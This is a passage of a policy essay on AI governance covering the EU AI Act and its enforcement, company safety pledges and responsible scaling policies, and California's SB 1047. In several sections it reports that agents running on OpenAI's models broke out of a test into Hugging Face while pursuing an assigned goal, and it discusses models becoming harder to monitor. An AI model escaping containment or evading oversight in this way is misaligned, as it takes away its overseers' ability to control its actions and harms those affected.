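In group A, however, the software flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In group B it flags 20, including 4 of the 80 who would not have. A defendant who would not have reoffended therefore has a 20% chance of being flagged in group A and a 5% chance in group B. Researchers proved in 2016 that as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the software wrongly flags some people, its results can't be equal across the groups on all three measures. Legislators can't decide which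 inequality to accept by collecting more data, and a principle that AI should be "fair" lets them put off the choice.

Rules against mass-casualty attacks avoid much of this difficulty, because almost everyone agrees that such attacks are terrible. Weld and Yampolskiy disagreed about superhuman AI, but Weld also worried that a terrorist might use AI to kill Americans. Disputes about such rules are mostly about how likely the harm is and whether the rule would prevent it, so evidence can narrow them. Values still affect how much people will give up to avoid a small chance of disaster, for example if the rule stops developers from publishing models that anyone can download and study.

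A duty to report incidents requires even less agreement. People who rank harms differently can all want to know what went wrong, though the drafters must still specify which incidents count. A ban on mass surveillance is much harder to agree on. A binding version of UNESCO's text would have to define the practice and let someone check for it, and governments that rely on mass surveillance would probably refuse to sign.

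## The European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021, while UNESCO was still negotiating its principles, the European Union proposed the AI Act, a law backed by fines. The Act is the fullest test so far of whether a binding law can keep up with general-purpose AI, because the technology changed greatly while legislators were drafting it. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text.

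### A law built around uses

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by its intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classify others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or rating borrowers. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data and let humans oversee the results. Most other AI would face no new duties. Each rule therefore started from a fairly well-understood harm, but the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) treats this omission as a clear case of law lagging behind technology, since the drafters had not anticipated models like ChatGPT's.

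National governments noticed the gap. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a text that would have let the Commission decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties on the developers of the underlying models.

In November 2023, with the talks almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and model developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they didn't want to burden. The negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks. It imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most powerful models, and left much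 of the detail to a code of practice.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | – |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | 0 |
| 8 December 2023 | Deal between Parliament and Council | 32 | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 20 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models apply | 51 | 32 |
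| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine their developers | 63 | 44 |
| 2 August 2027 | Older models must comply | 75 | 56 |

The rule delay for general-purpose models was 63 months, counted from the 2021 proposal. That count is a little unfair to the legislators, because the proposal didn't contain these duties. The delay was 44 months counted from either ChatGPT's release or the Council's text of December 2022, the first to cover general-purpose systems, which is about as long as it took to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency.

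Most of the delay came after legislators reached a deal. They agreed on the general-purpose chapter about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Over the next 32 months, lawyers and translators finished the text, the European Parliament and the Council voted on it, and the rules took effect through a two-year phase-in.

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 get two extra years to comply. This matters less for frontier models, because companies replace them quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so GPT-5 had to comply from the start. But people still use older models they have downloaded, and the delay leaves a real gap in the rules for those.

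### Two tiers of duties

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, roughly speaking, if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

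That tier is for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of these risks, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but not mass unemployment.

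The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common approximation puts training computation at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

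and its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. With 150 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, and the presumption doesn't apply, although the smaller model may be almost as capable.

The Act lets the Commission make exceptions to the threshold. It can put a smaller model in the upper tier because of what the model can do or how many people use it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

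According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that in extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

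### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers in the upper tier to report a serious incident "without undue delay", but a regulator and a company could argue for months about what that means. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report. Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with developers, academics and civil society groups.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
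|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines let an outsider tell whether a company was late. The code also makes the duty to reduce risks easier to check. Under it, a developer is asked to write down in advance what level of risk it would accept, and to send the Commission a report on the model before releasing it.

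The experts began in autumn 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late, which left developers 23 days before the duties took effect. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

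Signing is voluntary, so the code is formally soft law, but unlike the principles of 2016 to 2021, it is backed by a statute. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other way. In practice, the distinction between the code and the Act is already becoming less clear. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act's article on these models requires evaluation but doesn't specify who does it, and the requirement for outside testers, with some exceptions, comes from the code.

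### The Digital Omnibus: retreat or repair?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices a year later. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

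Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These dates are 79 and 87 months after the original proposal. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

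The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the postponement. Several countries were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the harmonised standards were late. These standards, written by European standards bodies, explain how to build and test a product so that it complies. The Commission had asked in May 2023 for them to be ready by April 2025.

The same law added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Legal 500 explains that a provider can break the rule unintentionally if its system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up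 to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat. A job applicant whom recruitment software unfairly rejects in early 2027 won't have the protection the Act promised, and a firm that rushes its product to market before December 2027 may avoid the duties for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that calls the Act a cautionary tale, slowed by fears about Europe's competitiveness.

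Defenders can reply that a company can't follow tests nobody has written, and that the final version is firmer than the one the Commission proposed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the proposal tied the new deadlines to the readiness of standards. That would have let a slow committee delay the law. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, new powers of inspection.

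For frontier developers, the Omnibus is better described as a repair than a retreat, since it postponed none of their main duties and strengthened their supervisor. For high-risk uses, it is a retreat in effect, even if the reasons were sound. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension because the new dates are fixed, although the Omnibus postponed earlier dates that were also fixed.

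The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly when it wants to. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act, and its image bans applied within 13 months of the proposal. As with blinding lasers, the harm was easy to picture and few respectable businesses depended on the product. Unlike the laser ban, however, the image bans came after many people had been hurt.

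### Leaving the detail to faster instruments

Verfassungsblog argued in December 2023 that the EU could act faster by letting the Commission amend parts of the Act without a full legislative procedure. Parliament had wanted to let the Commission add new areas to the high-risk list. The final Act lets the Commission add or change uses only within the existing areas, so addressing a danger in a new field still requires a new law.

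| Instrument | Who writes it | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full legislation | Parliament and Council | The AI Act | 39 months to enter into force |
| Amending legislation | Parliament and Council | The Digital Omnibus | 8 months to enter into force |
| Code of practice | Experts chosen by the Commission | Deadlines for incident reports | About 9 months |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Tests for high-risk systems | Missed a 23-month deadline |
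| Delegated act | Commission | A change to the 10²⁵ threshold | Drafting, then at least 3 months for objections |

Delegation produced both the fastest detailed rules in the table, the code, and the slowest, the standards. The code's drafters had a narrower job because they were writing for a small number of companies, while the standards bodies had to cover everything from exam software to medical devices. Standards committees also work by consensus, and their members include companies that will have to follow the standards.

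The deadline probably mattered as well. The duties on general-purpose models would apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not the code was ready, and if the code failed, the Commission could write common rules itself. A developer that delayed the drafting would have faced more uncertainty. The Act also let the Commission write substitutes for missing standards, but postponing the high-risk duties was easier.

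Delegation also reduces democratic control. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but they never voted on the code, which now determines much of what the safety duties mean. Verfassungsblog also largely dismisses the objection that easily changed rules make investors nervous, because Europe is already investing heavily in AI. The stronger worry may be that companies help to shape the detail and know much more about the models than anyone else involved.

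### The first months of enforcement

The Commission adopted its procedure for evaluating models on 20 July 2026, only 13 days before its enforcement powers began (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). In mid-July, about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

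The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by then.

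Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The safety campaign was smaller than that number suggests. Mondaq distinguishes two sets of letters. One asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to the 30-odd companies, which had not published a proper summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

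The second set is the best available evidence on whether the duties changed anything before the Commission could impose fines. Publishing a summary of the training data is one of the easier duties in the Act. It had applied to new models for more than a year, and more than 30 companies still hadn't done it. Some of them may have had only older models, for which they had another year to comply, but evidently not every company complied during a phase-in without sanctions.

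The reporting duty has worked somewhat better. Virkkunen told journalists in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. However, ECO also quotes her as saying that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A five-day reporting deadline is therefore of little use if a company takes a month to notice a break-in.

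In October the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Act's first enforcement test. It sent further questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked, among other things, how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says it applies once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

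Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks this is too slow. Uuk quotes him as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Four months is not long for a competition or privacy case in Brussels, though, and information requests are the usual first step. It is long compared with the pace of AI development, because in that time a developer may release a new model that makes its answers out of date.

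### Few staff and an angry ally

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Soares puts the team on regulation and compliance at 34 people and the safety team at 38. Most of the staff did other work, such as promoting AI in Europe. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. AP reported that 38 more people were joining, but Soares says these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, less than half the recommended number.

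More money would not entirely solve the problem. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that recruitment is slow, largely because EU pay is too low to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. A small staff must therefore choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and use its powers early, because the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control because they make headlines.

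The office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. etailment reports that the Commission is preparing secure test environments. Until those work, the office is unlikely to discover on its own that a developer has understated its model's abilities, whether by mistake or on purpose.

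American pressure makes each decision politically riskier. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened heavy retaliation. Most frontier AI developers are also American. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests too.

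The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes go ahead despite pressure. It is much harder to tell whether the pressure has stopped it from opening other cases, because officials rarely announce an investigation they decided against. Its handling of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon give a clearer sign. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

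## Company safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over general-purpose models, the White House tried the quicker method of asking developers for voluntary pledges. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". The companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

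The companies promised to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to share information about dangers, and to guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies also promised to reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer.

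The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best of these without testing it and not break its promise. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

### Scoring the promises

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

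| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores they describe fit 17%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

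These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also trained few models of their own and had little to protect. The scoring was generous in other ways. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The study can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior.

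The two people who scored each answer initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 judgments, partly because the commitments were vague. A codified rule should let a third party tell whether a company has complied, and many of these promises did not allow that.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Some developers then wrote more detailed rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. These frontier safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a model reaches a specific capability. They are an attempt to escape the evidence dilemma by letting a developer agree to a safeguard early and put it in place only if the danger appears.

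OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a safety commitment on cyberattacks. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model has "Critical" capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems, given only a broad goal.

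OpenAI tests for this during development and before release, but the definition sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which are well defended. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendation, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

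The safeguard is the least complete part. OpenAI promises to protect a Critical model even during development, since a model that can break into hardened systems might also be able to escape from OpenAI's own. But in April 2025 the company had not worked out what protection would be enough, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the standard. Taken literally, that would let work resume once the standard was written, even if the safeguards were not yet in place, although elsewhere in the framework OpenAI promises that adequate safeguards will be in place.

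The commitment had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, and that this work was still paused on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

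OpenAI acted on a suspicion, although the wording did not strictly require it to, and took 25 days to get from the suspicion to a finding, which is faster than any legislature works. However, OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the team's work on biological and cyber risks among other groups.

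### Sixteen companies in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments tried to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to publish them. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the companies also promised to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

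Because each company sets its own thresholds, one may release a model with a risk that another would call intolerable. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

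### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise of any of these companies in its original policy. It said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

By Anthropic's own account, the policy changed how the company acted. The policy's third safety level, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This was 20 months after it published the policy and 15 months before the European Commission could fine anyone for lacking such safeguards.

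Anthropic also changed its promises. A review in October 2024, reproduced by Anthropic (2026), found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal a model. Each change had a plausible reason, but Anthropic itself decided whether that reason was good enough.

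In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons, including that the company's tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Studies of this kind take so long that developers have stronger models by the time they finish, so the pacing problem affects even a company that can change its own rules at any time.

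Anthropic also said it had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

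The main argument, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

An example with invented numbers shows why pausing alone is unattractive. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. That developer bears all the losses from stopping but removes less than a fifth of the danger. A rule that halved the risk at all five would reduce the chance to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

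Critics see the change as evidence that the promise lasted only as long as it was easy to keep. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, a careful developer pausing while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it under those conditions. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The five-developer calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause by a leading company would alarm governments into acting or make it easier for others to stop.

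In Anthropic's defence, the promise was less firm than many people thought. Earlier versions of the policy allowed revisions and warned that Anthropic might make them if rivals made no similar commitments. The company also changed the policy openly, when it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would meet them. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

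Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or sharply accelerate it. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It doesn't promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it remains free to pause anyway.

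Other developers also face pressure from less cautious rivals. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI called for common safety thresholds so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

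A company will sometimes stop without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI did so with Astra, and according to RBC-Ukraine, it said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 despite losing ground to competitors. But OpenAI made both decisions after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's abandoned promise was meant to apply before anything went wrong, when it is much harder to persuade a company that the sacrifice is necessary.

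### Rules for the models themselves

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of rules it calls a constitution, and OpenAI trains its models to follow one it calls the Model Spec. Each company can revise its document in weeks and include instructions far too detailed for a statute. But each is writing rules for its own product, and a rule has no effect unless training makes the model follow it.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and "faithfulness to human intent". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, and that it was still exploring training methods to close the gap. Rules for models therefore also take time to phase in, and how long depends on research. OpenAI's admission doesn't show how often or how badly the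 models break the rules. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying evidence, because it happened while OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal the company had given them.

### Whether pledges are worth having

Companies can make safety pledges quickly and correct them easily. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy in under three years, while the EU needed eight months to pass one urgent amendment to the AI Act. The people who write these policies also know the models better than legislators do.

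Companies' safety frameworks have also given legislators something to copy. Anthropic says the frameworks informed the EU's Code of Practice and the laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators can also answer the objection that testing for biological risks is impossible by pointing to several companies that have done it.

Pledges are easy to revise, which is also their main weakness. Companies are most likely to keep a pledge when the safeguard demands little of them, as the ASL-3 classifiers did, and least likely when keeping it would mean losing their lead. Pledges are also uneven, since the careless company that worries Anthropic may never sign one, or may sign and score 13%. They can also delay law if politicians mistake them for a substitute, a danger Mittelstadt saw in ethics principles. White House officials called the 2023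 pledges a bridge to law, but in September 2026 the federal government was still asking developers to sign a voluntary accord.

Outside assessors could make safety pledges less dependent on companies' own judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR and three other organisations would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. This should make failures harder to hide, but it doesn't give the assessors the power to stop a release. Anthropic now thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties governed every relevant frontier developer and decided whether each developer's safety arguments were good enough, possibly through national regulation.

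## State laws in the United States and the argument over evidence, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, seven months after the White House collected its first pledges, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made similar promises enforceable. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill started the main US public debate on whether to legislate before an AI disaster, and later state laws reuse parts of it.

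### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. This computation threshold is ten times the one for the EU's upper tier.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm didn't count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

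Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check the company every year, and the company would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

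A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. It didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could still publish its weights. But the developer also had to take reasonable care over many modified copies that others made, which worried people who release open models. Read literally, the text covered a copy that someone had retrained with a modest amount of computation only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Someone who spent less than that to train the safeguards out of a model might therefore have created a version that nobody was responsible for.

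If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the legal standard could have risen without a new vote as the industry improved.

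### The veto

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, and so did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024), which published her article, notes that her own AI company had raised $230 million. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

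In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that model size was the wrong test. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

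The objection about size was good, but the bill partly addressed it by requiring a state agency to revise the computation threshold every year from 2027. The objection about settings is weaker, because a model can help someone make a weapon without running in a hospital or a bank. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and has no test of where a model is used, so his stated reasons probably don't fully explain the veto. SB 53 also requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill did.

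Newsom pointed to the federal government's AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and gave it a more commercial mission. Waiting for evidence is only worthwhile if someone keeps collecting it. Wiener complained, in a post quoted by Legal Dive, that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

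### How much evidence is enough?

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on a better approach. Li also co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which argues that scientific understanding should guide AI policy. Researchers who take this view often ask about marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what someone could already do with a search engine and a textbook. SB 1047 applied the same idea by excluding harm caused by information available elsewhere. Without such a comparison, legislators may restrict a model for giving help that people could get from any library.

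Bommasani and colleagues want policies that produce evidence, rather than inaction until it arrives. Such policies could encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring strong evidence before regulating favours inaction. Their main historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades calling for more research. In 1969 a cigarette executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Evidence about AI is also skewed, because developers know the most about their models and choose what to publish, researchers study the effects that are easiest to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The paper lists 15 measures that would help governments learn about risks, including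 model registration, incident reporting, independent assessments and whistleblower protection.

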